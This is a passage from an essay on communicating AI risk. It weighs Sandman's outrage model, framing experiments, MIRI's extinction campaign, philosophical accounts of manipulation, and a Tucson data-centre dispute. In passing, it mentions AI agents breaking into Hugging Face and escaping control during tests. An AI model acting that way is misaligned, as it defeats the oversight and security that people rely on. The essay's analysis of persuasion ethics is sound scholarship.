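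Sandman regards apathy as normal because nobody has enough outrage for every cause, so causes compete with one another. He tells clients to "Get your slice of the fearfulness pie!" and says they needn't worry about turning the public into nervous wrecks, since a successful campaign only takes fear away from other campaigns.

Sandman offers very little evidence for his law. Calls to pollution hotlines fell sharply in the weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and he had heard, but could not confirm, that people also wore seat belts less. But he exempts emergencies from the law because, he says, people then draw on reserves of outrage, so the total can rise. His best example therefore comes from a time when the law does not apply. The exemption also covers imagined emergencies, which makes the law hard to refute. If a warning about AI left people more worried in total, Sandman could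 say that they had taken it for an emergency.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest relevant experiments. In three studies between February and June 2024, the researchers recruited 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some read five news headlines, with opening paragraphs, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, to keep the quality of the writing consistent across groups.

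The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first study they slightly increased it. The main exception came in the second study, where readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance once the researchers corrected for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third study. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

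This is good evidence against the distraction argument, at least for individuals who have just read a few headlines. It is weaker evidence against Sandman, who never said that outrage about extinction must reduce outrage about biased algorithms. It could instead reduce worry about crime or the rent. Ratings of likelihood and impact also don't measure outrage, and a questionnaire lets people rate every danger highly without having to choose among them. A fair test would follow people for weeks and ask how upset they were about many things unrelated to AI.

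Psychologists have studied something close to this under the name "finite pool of worry", mostly to find out whether new troubles reduce concern about climate change. The COVID-19 pandemic was a natural test. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020, and found little sign that their concern about climate change had fallen. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) found support for a limit on attention but not on worry. Sandman could call the pandemic an emergency as well. Even so, the simplest reading is that people can worry about several things at once but can't think or talk about them all at once.

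If attention is limited, extinction warnings could still crowd out other concerns in ways that surveys of individuals would not detect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see AI, points out that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A parliamentary committee, for example, can hold only so many hearings a year. But someone writing a leaflet has no good reason to leave out extinction for fear that readers will care less about deepfakes.

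Sandman's reassurance about frightening people looks less reliable. If worry is not a fixed quantity, a campaign can add to it, and people already very concerned about AI may end up more worried overall.

### MIRI's "Do Not Accept" campaign

In November 2026, MIRI launched an advertising campaign centred on extinction. It made a short film with the agency Don't Panic, and planned to show it in cinemas and to run outdoor advertising in New York. The campaign's website, *Do not accept*, imitates the terms and conditions that people agree to without reading. It tells visitors that they have accepted that AI systems are "already escaping our control", that nobody understands how they work, that companies keep breaking their safety promises, and that all this "will very likely kill everyone". Each term comes with sources, and at the end visitors can add their names to say that they do not accept.

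This is skilful by Sandman's list of outrage factors, because the familiar image of a contract that nobody chose to sign combines coercion, control by others and distrust. Earlier in the year, a campaign called "Protect What's Human" had taken the approach that Trippenbach and colleagues would recommend. According to The National (2026), it gave a prominent role to Megan Garcia, a bereaved mother who had sued technology companies.

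On the forum LessWrong, rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, doubted that MIRI's film would convince anyone new to the subject. The film doesn't define superintelligence, and it asserts that superintelligence threatens everything we love without saying why. rcc didn't object to emotion, but complained that the film makes viewers feel that extinction would be terrible, which they already believed, and then asks them to oppose superintelligence without connecting the two. rcc compared it to an advertisement announcing that scientists are trying to kill you, with a web address for details.

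Other users disagreed. Caleb Biddulph replied that plenty of people already distrust AI companies and know the idea of murderous machines from *The Terminator*, and that many respond better to feeling first and argument later. Seth Herd thought any advertising was better than none, because having none suggests that few people really care. He added that even a simple reminder is now meaningful to people who remember that AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. rcc answered that most people's idea of AI comes from bad helpdesk chatbots, which makes *The Terminator* seem very far away.

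Herd and rcc are partly arguing about different audiences. Herd is probably right that a reminder may be enough for people who are already uneasy. But people who have never seen why a chatbot company might endanger humanity need the link that rcc says is missing. The website has some of that explanation, but only people curious enough to visit will see it.

Under the claim that AI will very likely kill everyone, the website displays the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, which hundreds of researchers and executives signed. The statement says that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, but doesn't say that extinction is likely. Many people who put the chance at 5% could sign it. A visitor may well believe, wrongly, that all the signatories think AI will probably kill everyone.

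No published data yet show whether the campaign has changed anyone's mind. The number of signatures won't show this either, because many signers will have agreed with MIRI before they saw the film.

### How to test a message

None of the four main studies did everything that a campaigner would want from a test.

| Study | Control group | Later follow-up | Behaviour | Accuracy of what people learned |
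|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
| Kestin and Soares | No | No | No | No |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Yes | No | A petition, but the main results concern opinions | No |
| Zhou and colleagues | Yes, with a standard disclaimer | No | No | No |

MIRI's film would be a good subject for a better test because the dispute over it is factual. A researcher could randomly divide a few thousand people who know little about AI into three groups. The first would watch an unrelated advertisement as long as the film, the second would watch the film, and the third would watch the film with thirty extra seconds on how superintelligence could lead to extinction. The third group should be clearly more convinced than the second if rcc is right, while the explanation should make little difference at first if Biddulph is right.

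The researcher should ask everyone the same questions right after the film and again a month later. Part of any immediate effect is politeness or surprise, and a campaign that wants votes or letters needs an effect that lasts. The researcher should also plan for dropouts, because people who found the film unbearable may be the least willing to come back.

Behaviour is harder to measure than opinion, but worth measuring. MIRI already asks its supporters to contact their representatives and to pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 others do. Researchers could give each group its own link to a letter and count how many people send it. Few will, so the groups have to be large. Suppose 2% of the control group would write anyway and the film raises that to 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about 7.84 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03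 × 0.97) ÷ 0.01², or roughly 3,800 people. Each group would be larger than the entire sample in Hoes and Gilardi's first study, which helps explain why researchers so often measure opinions instead.

An organisation that already plans to advertise can get some of this information at little extra cost. MIRI could randomly choose which of several similar cities get the cinema advertisements first. Its website asks people who sign to give their city or town, so MIRI could then compare signatures per head in cities with and without the advertisements.

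Finally, a test should measure what people understood as well as how worried they are. Researchers could ask viewers what the AI agents did at Hugging Face and how widely expert estimates of the danger vary. They should also look separately at people who began with very low and very high estimates of the risk. People who are sure the risk is zero and people who are sure of doom have both gone beyond the evidence, so an accurate message should bring them closer together. In the Harvard test, people's starting estimates did not reliably predict whose estimates would change.

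## Judging whether raised outrage is calibration or manipulation

A campaign group can know that its message works without knowing whether it is right to send it. Raising outrage about advanced AI until it matches the hazard might correct people's feelings, or it might manipulate them. The case for calling it a correction has three premises:

1. People attend to risks in proportion to how much those risks upset them.
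2. Outrage about losing control of AI falls short of the hazard.
3. Making up the shortfall improves people's judgement.

If all three are true, a campaigner who raises outrage is calibrating, which means bringing the strength of a belief or feeling into line with the evidence.

### Testing the premises

The premise about attention is roughly right. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) adopts the view that emotions steer what people notice. Fear makes us notice the tornado, and joy makes us notice that our lottery numbers have come up. But "in proportion" is too strong. Loss of control has most of the outrage factors, yet few voters bring it up. It is enough for the argument that people seldom think for long about a danger that leaves them calm. But when people are upset, their attention goes to whatever upset them. Someone furious about a data centre's hum will think a lot about data centres,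 but no more than before about whether anyone could shut down a rogue AI agent.

The premise that fear falls short of the hazard assumes that both can be measured on one scale. The philosopher Justin D'Arms explains why that is difficult in an interview with Scarantino (2016), *On Emotions And Sentimental Values, With Implications For Affective Science*. Parents may agree on how likely a child is to get concussion from heading a football, and how bad concussion is, but still disagree about whether heading is dangerous. D'Arms thinks their disagreement is about how much fear the risk merits, which the figures alone can't settle. A rational alien without emotions would find our idea of danger puzzling, because it would just adjust its behaviour a little for each extra bit of risk.

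People can still fall short by their own standards. In *Dimensions of Emotional Fit*, Mason describes Beatrice, whose guilt correctly reflects that what she did was very grave but hardly moves her to make amends. Mason argues that her guilt is too weak, because an emotion's strength includes how far it moves us to act. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% and never thinks about it again is in much the same position. The premise is true of that person, but not of someone who has studied the arguments and thinks the risk negligible. Whether it is true of the public depends on an estimate that experts dispute.

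The last premise is the weakest, because making up a shortfall in outrage can improve one judgement and spoil another. Suppose a woman who has never thought about AI sees a film about murderous robots and ends up exactly as worried as the evidence warrants. She now takes the subject seriously, which is an improvement, but her level of worry is right only by luck. If researchers found a reliable way to control AI agents, she would stay just as worried, because her worry never depended on how controllable they are. Raising outrage improves judgement only if the right things cause it, so how a campaigner raises it matters as well as how far.

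### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about what it is. On one common view, manipulators bypass their target's reason. Subliminal advertising would be a clear case if it worked as well as people imagine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) notes that everyday tactics such as guilt trips don't bypass reason so completely. But if every appeal to feeling counts as bypassing reason, the definition is far too broad. Graphic pictures of the harm smoking does, for example, are not obviously manipulative, even when viewers learn nothing new from them.

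A manipulator might instead interfere with people's reasoning. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) gives the example of officials who want a law that will tighten their grip on power. They frighten the public through a compliant media, then present the law as a security measure, and it passes because frightened people give too much weight to anything that promises safety. An AI campaign that alarms people and then asks them to support a bill follows the same sequence. It is easier to defend than the officials' campaign if the bill would reduce the danger and people are still calm enough to ask about its drawbacks for them.

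Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence that subverts another person's power to decide. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, they add that online manipulators target weaknesses in how people make decisions. A campaign would fit this description if it used browsing histories to find anxious parents and showed them its most frightening advertisement without telling them why they were seeing it. But manipulation need not be hidden. People usually notice when someone is nagging them or trying to make them feel guilty. A campaigner who tells parents that their children's deaths will be their fault if they don't sign a petition is manipulating them openly.

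Noggle compares a manipulator to someone who adjusts three psychological levers in another person: belief, desire and emotion. Each has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should follow what people think they have reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. Manipulating someone means trying to move a lever away from what the manipulator thinks is its ideal setting. In one of his examples, Mary has to cancel a picnic, and Paul, who dislikes her, manipulates Peter by trying to make him angry with her when only disappointment is called for. Someone who vividly describes starving children in Rwanda so that a listener gives their suffering the weight the speaker thinks it deserves is not manipulating the listener.

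Noggle uses the influencer's own standard for two reasons. It makes manipulation parallel to lying, since a person who sincerely says something false isn't lying. It also lets people tell whether they are manipulating someone, and a rule against manipulation would be of little use if they couldn't.

On this view, a campaigner who sincerely believes extinction is almost certain, and terrifies an audience accordingly, is not a manipulator, however poor the evidence. Noggle accepts the same result for a racist who sincerely tries to spread racial fear, and says we should condemn the racist for other reasons. We can therefore use his definition to judge whether campaigners are being honest with their audience, but not whether the audience ends up better calibrated. The definition is also hard for outsiders to apply. To know whether Smith manipulated Jones into anger, we would have to know how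 angry Smith thought Jones should be, how angry Smith thought Jones already was, and what effect Smith expected to have.

Gorin rejects the assumption that manipulation has to damage anyone's reasoning. He imagines planning to tell you an outrageous lie in two months and spending that time giving you sensible advice and true information so that you will believe it. You have good reasons to trust him and reason perfectly well, but he is manipulating you. In another case, a presidential candidate called Green cares only about global warming, which she knows will not win her the election. She argues persuasively for whatever policies polling experts say are popular, wins, and then pushes through climate policies that most of her voters oppose. Manipulators choose reasons by how well they work, so they will use good reasons when those work best.

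Green resembles a campaigner who wins parents' support by talking about teenagers and chatbots but mainly wants controls on the most capable AI systems. The facts about chatbots may be true, and the parents may be right to worry. Whether the campaigner is manipulating the parents depends largely on whether they know about the larger aim. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend a strategy of this kind in a paper anyone can read, but few parents will come across it.

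Gorin also objects that Noggle overlooks paternalistic manipulation, in which someone steers people towards behaviour that is good for them. Noggle's definition partly answers this, because it counts lying to get people to do the right thing as manipulation. A campaigner who does so is trying to give people a belief that the campaigner thinks is false. Deliberately leaving out a relevant fact, as Green does, also counts. The two philosophers therefore agree about more cases than their dispute suggests.

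Campaigners can assess an accusation of manipulation without a definition that everyone accepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Anne Barnhill's suggestion to identify the feature of a message that prompts the accusation and ask whether that kind of influence is wrong.

### Fitting emotions

In the sense that D'Arms and his fellow philosopher Daniel Jacobson have made standard, an emotion is fitting if its object has the features the emotion presents it as having. Fear fits what is dangerous, and anger fits a wrong. Whether the emotion is useful or decent to feel is a separate question. In the interview with Scarantino, D'Arms imagines having to clean a young soldier's disfiguring wound. It would be better for the soldier if he felt no disgust, but the wound would still be disgusting. D'Arms and Jacobson use the term "moralistic fallacy" for concluding that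 an emotion doesn't fit because it would be wrong to feel it.

People on both sides of the argument about AI can make the mistake of judging fear by its consequences. A campaigner may say that everyone should be terrified because nothing else will produce a treaty, while an official may say that everyone should stay calm because panic would damage the economy. Either could be right about the consequences, but neither has said anything about how dangerous AI is. Yao (2023) explains in *The good fit* that D'Arms and Jacobson treat the fit of an emotion like the truth of a belief, which only evidence can establish. They describe a brave soldier who is better off without fear in a battle his side must not lose, even though the battle is fearsome.

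Yao accepts that an emotion's consequences can't show whether it fits the situation, but argues that no one can judge this in a morally neutral way, because feeling accurately requires caring about the right things. The objection is convincing for anger. Anger at an AI company fits only if the company has wronged someone, and a person who doesn't care about honesty or consent will judge that badly. The objection matters less for fear of extinction, because that dispute is mostly about what AI systems will do.

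A fitting emotion must also have about the right strength. Mason describes Tony, who correctly sees something as mildly dangerous but can think of nothing else and is desperate to get away from it. His fear is out of proportion to the danger. By the same reasoning, a campaign could give people an accurate estimate of the risk from AI and still leave some of them far too frightened.

### The right amount of the wrong feeling

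Sandman's word "outrage" covers concern, fear and anger together, so the total can be right when the parts are wrong. Suppose we could score each feeling, and that the hazard of losing control of AI merits a fear of 7. A voter has a fear of 3 and an anger of 1, for a total outrage of 4. A campaign about greedy technology billionaires then raises her anger to 4. Her outrage is now 7, which appears to match the hazard, but her fear of losing control of AI is still 3. She may well vote to tax the billionaires and do nothing about AI agents.

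Many outrage factors are not evidence of danger, though some are, or at least overlap with it. For example, a risk that could kill everyone at once is catastrophic both on Sandman's list of outrage factors and in a risk assessor's calculations. But unfairness and the lack of public consent would deserve just as much anger if AI turned out to be harmless.

Distrust is harder to classify, because a company's conduct can be evidence about its products. Suppose someone puts the chance of a catastrophe at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and then learns that an AI company has concealed a failed safety test. If such concealment is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, the odds double to 2 to 19, and the probability rises to about 9.5%. If companies are equally likely to hide a failed test either way, to avoid embarrassment, the probability stays at 5%. The company deserves much the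 same anger in both cases, and a furious person is likely not to ask which case applies.

Sandman thinks something like this happened to the health officials who campaigned against e-cigarettes. Tobacco companies had killed millions of people and had fooled the health profession about filters and "light" cigarettes, so Sandman considers the officials' hatred of the industry justified, but he thinks this hatred made it hard for them to think rationally about vaping. He suggests that things might have gone very differently if Michael Bloomberg, who funds anti-smoking campaigns, and not the tobacco company Altria, had bought a large stake in the e-cigarette maker Juul.

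He was guessing at the officials' motives, but his thought experiment is easy to adapt to AI. People who fear an AI model can ask whether they would fear it as much if a university they trusted had built it. Some difference is reasonable, since a careful developer is less likely to have an accident. If nearly all the fear disappears, most of it was about the company that built the model.

Anger can also be judged by standards that have little to do with the size of a hazard. In *A Modest Defence of Somewhat Selective Outrage*, Piovarchy and Siskind (2025) discuss why many Americans were outraged when Syria's government killed people with chemical weapons in 2013, although it had already killed far more people with other weapons and aroused much less protest. They argue that uneven outrage can do good, because people have limited resources for enforcing norms and may do better to concentrate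 on well-established ones. Public outrage over an AI company's broken safety promise could do good in the same way, even if the breach hurt nobody, by making the next promise harder to break.

That argument concerns what anger achieves, not whether it is warranted, but it still counts against the idea that a campaigner should adjust anger to match the hazard. Anger should depend on what people have done rather than on what might happen, which should determine fear.

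### Five questions to ask about a message

A campaigner can turn these arguments into five questions.

1. **Is it the right kind of feeling?** Danger calls for concern or fear, and wrongdoing calls for anger. A message about both should let readers see which is which.
2. **Is it proportionate?** The campaigner has to name an estimate of the hazard and ask whether the feeling suits it. A fairly wide range of reactions may be reasonable, so this question can rule out only clear overreactions and underreactions.
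3. **Does it rest on relevant evidence?** In another of Noggle's examples, Jack and Jill are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack reminds Jill that she may lose her job, because he knows that anxiety will make her give in. What he says is true and has nothing to do with the decision. The complaint that rcc made about MIRI's film, that it stirs up feelings about extinction without linking extinction to superintelligence, is also about relevance.
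4. **Would the feeling weaken if the evidence did?** Campaigners can write down in advance which findings would make them tone the message down. Researchers can test the audience by telling some readers that a central claim has turned out to be false, then checking whether their worry falls.
5. **Would the method survive disclosure?** The campaigner can imagine adding a sentence that explains how the message works. "We chose this photograph because figures leave most people unmoved" would do little harm. "We mention your electricity bill because you wouldn't otherwise care about superintelligence" would ruin the advertisement.

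Disclosure helps people detect hidden influence, but it doesn't rule out manipulation through open pressure. The campaigner who blames parents for their children's deaths could explain the method in full, and it might still work. We can identify the problem in that case by asking about the kind of feeling, because a parent who ignores a petition has done nothing to deserve such guilt.

### Trying the questions on four messages

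Imagine four short advertisements. The company in the second is fictional, and the researcher in the third is Jacob Coxon.

- **The bills message:** "Tech billionaires get richer while your electricity bill goes up. Help us stop superintelligence before it kills us all."
- **The promise message:** "This company promised to let outside experts test its new AI. It released the AI untested. Ask Congress to make the tests compulsory."
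- **The bedroom message:** "Picture your daughter's bedroom, empty for ever. A former AI company researcher puts the chance of human extinction within ten years at 10%."
- **The reassuring message:** "Relax. People panic about every new technology, and engineers can always switch an AI off."

| Question | Bills | Promise | Bedroom | Reassuring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right kind of feeling? | No. Anger about money takes the place of fear. | Yes. Anger fits a broken promise. | Yes. Fear fits a threat to life. | Yes, if the danger is small. |
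| Proportionate? | Unclear, since it gives no estimate. | Yes, if the anger is about the breach. | Only if the 10% is about right. | Only if the danger is small. |
| Relevant evidence? | No. Bills say nothing about extinction. | Yes, if the facts are correct. | In part. The figure is relevant but one-sided. | Hardly any. Past panics prove little, and experts dispute the claim about switching off. |
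| Would it weaken with the evidence? | No. The bills would be just as high if AI were safe. | Yes. It would collapse if the tests had taken place. | Not much. The picture hurts as much at 0.1%. | No. Its author could repeat it after any incident. |
| Would it survive disclosure? | No. | Yes. | Probably. | Doubtful, if the author sells AI. |

The promise message does best, partly because it makes no claim about extinction. Its readers may therefore become angrier without worrying more about losing control of AI. This makes it less useful to a campaigner who cares mainly about extinction, but both the anger and the remedy fit the offence.

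The bills message combines a fair complaint about electricity prices with a separate claim about superintelligence. No added sentence would fix this, so the campaign should run them as two advertisements.

The bedroom message is the hardest to judge. A defender can cite Noggle's example of the children in Rwanda, since many people feel little when they read the word "extinction" and the picture makes them feel what it means. But the picture shows only how bad the outcome would be, and readers depend on one worried person's estimate of how likely it is. Adding the sceptics' view would help, but if test readers still remember only the bedroom, the campaign should find a milder picture.

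The reassuring message does nearly as badly as the one about bills, though people are much less likely to call it manipulative. In May 2026, CNN warned of "calm-mongering" in the headline of a story about a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship. Sandman had told the reporter that officials should acknowledge what they didn't know and accept that people would imagine another COVID. A better reassurance about AI might read: "It makes sense to worry after this summer's break-ins. Nobody has permanently lost control of an AI system, and many experts think it very unlikely, though they can't rule it out."

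### When nobody agrees on the hazard

Calibrating outrage requires knowing how much outrage the hazard warrants, and experts disagree about that. If one honest campaigner tries to frighten an audience and another tries to calm it, each would claim to be correcting the public, and Noggle would call neither a manipulator.

This objection succeeds against anyone who defends raising outrage only by saying that it matches the hazard, because that assumes the main point in dispute. It matters much less for the other questions. People who disagree about the probability of extinction can agree that an electricity bill is not evidence for it, and that a campaign should not hide its aims. A campaigner can also aim for consistency instead of a fixed level of outrage. This means helping people estimate the risk themselves and then asking whether their feelings and actions fit that estimate, and some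 will conclude that they should worry less.

A campaigner may reply that no message is neutral, so a frightening one is nothing special. A surgeon has to describe an operation somehow, and some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose it if they hear that 90% survive than if they hear that 10% die. Similarly, a company that describes a break-in by its agents as "unexpected behaviour during testing" shapes people's feelings as much as a campaigner who calls it an escape.

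The reply is correct, and bland messages need the same scrutiny as alarming ones. But it does not excuse every kind of influence a campaigner might choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jones, who is on an underground train so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into one another. He deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes, so that the rival will be late for the interview. Jones is to blame for that bump, even though some bumping was inevitable. Similarly, the surgeon has to put one figure first but can still give both.

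### Whether a catastrophe would justify exaggeration

Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an FBI interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she hid a bomb, which seems clearly justified. On a common view, there is a presumption against manipulation, but preventing a great harm can outweigh it if there is no better way to prevent that harm.

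A campaigner who fears extinction can use expected value to justify exaggeration. If an exaggeration lowered the chance that AI kills everyone by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save 0.001 × 8 billion, or 8 million, lives in expectation, which makes a misleading advertisement look trivial by comparison.

But the interrogator knows that the bomb exists, deals with one guilty person and has to succeed only once. The campaigner is unsure how large the hazard is, misleads millions of innocent people and will need them to believe later warnings. The calculation also leaves out the chance that the exaggeration makes matters worse. If people found out and then ignored a true warning, the risk could easily rise by more than a tenth of a percentage point. Nobody knows the size of either effect, so the 8 million is a guess about the benefits that leaves out the harms.

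Public health provides some evidence of the harm manipulation can do. In two 2025 talks, both called *Earned Mistrust*, Sandman argued that health agencies and experts often tell "noble lies", which mislead the public for its own good. His older examples were mostly about polio vaccination and measles, and his COVID examples were about masks, vaccine safety, the origin of the virus and whether it spreads through the air. He had long predicted that such lies would backfire, and he believes they finally did during the pandemic. He gave the first talk to a department of Johns Hopkins University's school of public health, and was a little surprised by how few listeners objected. They were more interested in how to earn trust back.

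A defender of noble lies can answer that the lies may have saved more lives than were lost through the resulting distrust. The full title of the talks supports this defence, since it includes the claim that public health "got away with it long before COVID". If health officials could mislead people for decades before losing their trust, an AI campaigner who expects the next few years to be decisive might take the same risk.

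The defender can also question whether dishonesty caused the loss of trust. A hostile political movement, which the vaccine scientist Peter Hotez describes in his 2023 book *The Deadly Rise of Anti-science*, is a plausible rival explanation, especially since Sandman himself says public health lost trust most on the right. Sandman thinks it is self-defeating for the profession to blame "anti-science" instead of examining its own errors. Both explanations may be partly true, and nobody can rerun the pandemic with franker officials to find out how much each contributed.

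Even if misleading the public once worked for health agencies, it is riskier for AI campaigners. They start with little public trust, whereas the agencies had a great deal. They also face rich opponents who will check their claims, and they want rules that voters will have to support for years. The other side could use the same excuse, since someone who sincerely believes that slowing AI down would delay cures and lead to millions of deaths could lie to calm the public for an equally noble reason. If both sides lied, people couldn't learn from either how dangerous AI is.

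### The charge that warnings are marketing

When the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, some critics saw it as advertising. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that companies valued so highly have to appear to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing seems more powerful than a technology that could cause extinction. He points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering trillion-dollar stock market listings, and that industry figures had given very similar warnings in 2023, before investors put in hundreds of billions of dollars more.

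Lennard's (2026) argument in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* depends little on what the executives believe. She argues that talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid discussing the harms AI already causes, and she finds it suspicious that the warnings came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are evidence against the claim that such talk distracts ordinary readers from existing harms, but not against the claim that it distracts politicians.

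People who call the warnings marketing may mean that the executives are insincere, that the warnings help to sell AI, or that the danger isn't real. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

Whether the executives are manipulators in Noggle's sense depends on whether they believe their warnings. A sincere warning isn't manipulative even if it also attracts investors, but an executive who privately thinks the warning is nonsense is manipulating the public even if the danger turns out to be real. Outsiders can seldom tell whether an executive is sincere. Coxon wrote that the fears of people building AI were "not a marketing stunt", but this is weak evidence because a marketer would also say it. Coxon's resignation is better evidence because it meant giving up a job.

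There is little evidence on whether the warnings help AI companies sell their products. Lennard notes that AI stocks fell during the September warnings, which counts against the simplest version of the charge, though prices over a few days have many causes and a reputation for power might still benefit the companies later. Serazio has studied more than 70 television commercials for AI, and the themes he mentions are efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. In paid advertising, the companies therefore seem to prefer positive messages to warnings of extinction, though investors may be a different audience. Serazio says that the warnings are part of the sales pitch "intentional or not", which may be true of their effect but gives no way to distinguish an honest warning from a cynical one.

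None of this settles whether the danger is real. Suppose an executive would warn of extinction whether or not it was likely, because the warning is good for business. Then the warning is no evidence, and a listener who put the risk at 5% beforehand should leave it at 5% rather than lower it to zero. The listener needs evidence that doesn't depend on the executive's word, such as what AI agents have done in tests and how independent researchers interpret the results. Someone who decides that AI must be safe because Dario Amodei has something to sell, or that it must be deadly because he is rich, is treating a dislike of him as evidence about AI.

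## Communicating when people are already upset about AI

People who are already shouting about a data centre at a council meeting, or lying awake over human extinction, don't need their outrage raised. They need outrage management, which deals with whatever upset them, if the hazard is small, and crisis communication, which helps them cope with the danger, if it is large.

Communicators can do harm by calming people who are in serious danger, or by treating a small hazard as an emergency. Sandman (2008), in *Managing Justified Outrage*, argues that people in serious danger need their outrage because it moves them to protect themselves. He thinks it is unethical for a company to calm the neighbours of a planned project that nobody could rationally agree to live beside. If a small hazard is treated as an emergency, residents who are angry because a developer ignored their letters would get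 advice on coping with fear instead of a reply.

The same column also covers projects that endanger nobody but are still a bad deal for the neighbours, a case Sandman's basic model leaves out. The neighbours get the noise and lower property values, while others get most of the benefits. Sandman thinks they are right to object. He would still try to calm them so that they can bargain for a better deal, because outraged opponents care more about making the company lose.

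Loss of control over AI is harder to place because experts disagree about the hazard. A communicator who can't settle that dispute can still use the methods shared by both tasks, such as admitting mistakes and uncertainty, and avoid methods meant only to make people less afraid.

### What outrage management asks of a company

In *Does Outrage Management Belong in the Public Engagement Toolkit?*, Sandman (2025) lists his main strategies for managing outrage: apologising for past mistakes, acknowledging current problems, sharing control, letting outsiders hold the company to account, and giving critics credit for the improvements they forced.

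Sandman wants companies to bring up their past misconduct repeatedly. *Advice on Making Nice* (Burton, 1999) quotes him on misdeeds already on the public record: "You should wallow in them." For undiscovered misconduct that could send someone to jail, he suggests seeing a lawyer first.

Acknowledging current problems includes conceding that opponents have a point. One of Sandman's clients wanted to build a wind farm near a pleasant small town and kept saying it couldn't understand how anyone could object to clean energy. Sandman told the company to admit that wind farms are noisy, that most people find them ugly and that they need high-tension power lines. A data centre developer could likewise admit that its building will hum and use a lot of electricity.

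Sandman's best example of sharing control is a gold company that wanted to open a mine in an American desert. The company privately believed that environmental groups could block its permits, so he advised it to promise them a veto, which would make it safe for them to negotiate. The groups eventually agreed to stay neutral. In return, the company wrote its permit conditions into a contract that the groups could enforce themselves, and offered them a royalty on every ton of ore. Each year the groups would vote on how well the company was looking after the environment. If they were satisfied, they could spend the royalty on any environmental cause; otherwise, they had to spend it on reducing the mine's damage. The arrangement was barely tested, because the mine didn't get very far.

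Giving critics credit is less expensive but hurts managers' pride more. An AI company that tightened its tests after a campaign group complained would have to credit the group by name rather than present the change as its own idea. Sandman (1995), in *The Nature of Outrage*, warns that managers facing outraged people are nearly always outraged too, and that they describe decisions made in anger as strategy. He also thinks a company's supporters should stay away from meetings with its critics, because the supporters are likely to get angry when the company makes concessions.

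All of this requires a company to change its conduct as well as its words. Sandman has found that outraged people can almost always name something the company really did to upset them. If it broke a promise, a better press release won't fix that. In The Synergist, he compares activists and journalists to vultures, which don't kill their prey, and tells companies to work out what keeps attracting them. The comparison doesn't fully fit AI, because a data centre developer with a clean record may face anger it did nothing to cause in a town that already distrusts the whole industry. Even then, its own conduct is the only part of the problem it can change.

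Conduct that reduces outrage may do nothing about the hazard. A company that apologises for a leak still has to mend the pipe.

### Project Blue in Tucson

In June 2025, Pima County in Arizona agreed to sell land to the developer Beale Infrastructure for a data centre campus called Project Blue. The sale depended on the city of Tucson annexing the site, according to the city's fact page, *Project Blue*. Beale planned to bring in Amazon's cloud computing business. Opponents objected to the water and energy the campus would use, and WRE News' *Tucson Rejects Proposal for 290-Acre Data Center* (2025) mentions a report that city officials had signed a non-disclosure agreement. New Project Media's *Tucson, AZ ends USD 3.6bn AWS-linked Project Blue, plans new regulations* puts the campus's expected electricity demand at 400 to 600 megawatts, or up to 1.3 gigawatts with a second site.

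Beale Infrastructure's presentations stressed the benefits. Slides for its *Project Blue Virtual Town Hall* (2025), held on 31 July, listed tax revenue, well-paid jobs and "minimal traffic impacts". At a public meeting on 4 August, the company promised to replace at least 100% of the water it consumed and to spend over $100 million on bringing reclaimed water to the south-east of the city. It called the project "net water positive", and the city repeated the phrase on its page before the council had voted on the annexation. This gave residents a reason to doubt that the city was neutral.

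Many residents came out of the information sessions angrier, according to Tucson Spotlight's *Tucson council blocks Amazon data center after public outcry*. Councilwoman Nikki Lee wrote in her newsletter that Beale's representatives had told her they would build in the region whatever the council decided, according to Tucson Spotlight's *Project Blue not dead yet, Tucson officials warn*. On 6 August the council voted unanimously against the project. AZ Luminaria's *Tucson City Council rejects Project Blue amid intense community pressure* (2025) describes opponents packed into the chamber jumping up and cheering. One council member said, "I'm not anti-tech, I'm anti-extraction," the Arizona Daily Star reported. That objection is about who profits, so figures about reclaimed water don't answer it.

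The table shows Beale's score, from 0 to 2, on each of Sandman's methods. The scores are judgements based on Beale's slides, its press release after the vote and the local reporting.

| Method | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging past misconduct | 0 | The reported non-disclosure agreement had raised suspicions of secrecy, but Beale described its sessions as "open information-sharing". |
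| Acknowledging current problems | 1 | The plan to replace the water conceded that water mattered, but the slogan turned a drawback into a benefit. |
| Sharing control | 0 | Residents could ask questions, while Beale reportedly meant to build in the region regardless. |
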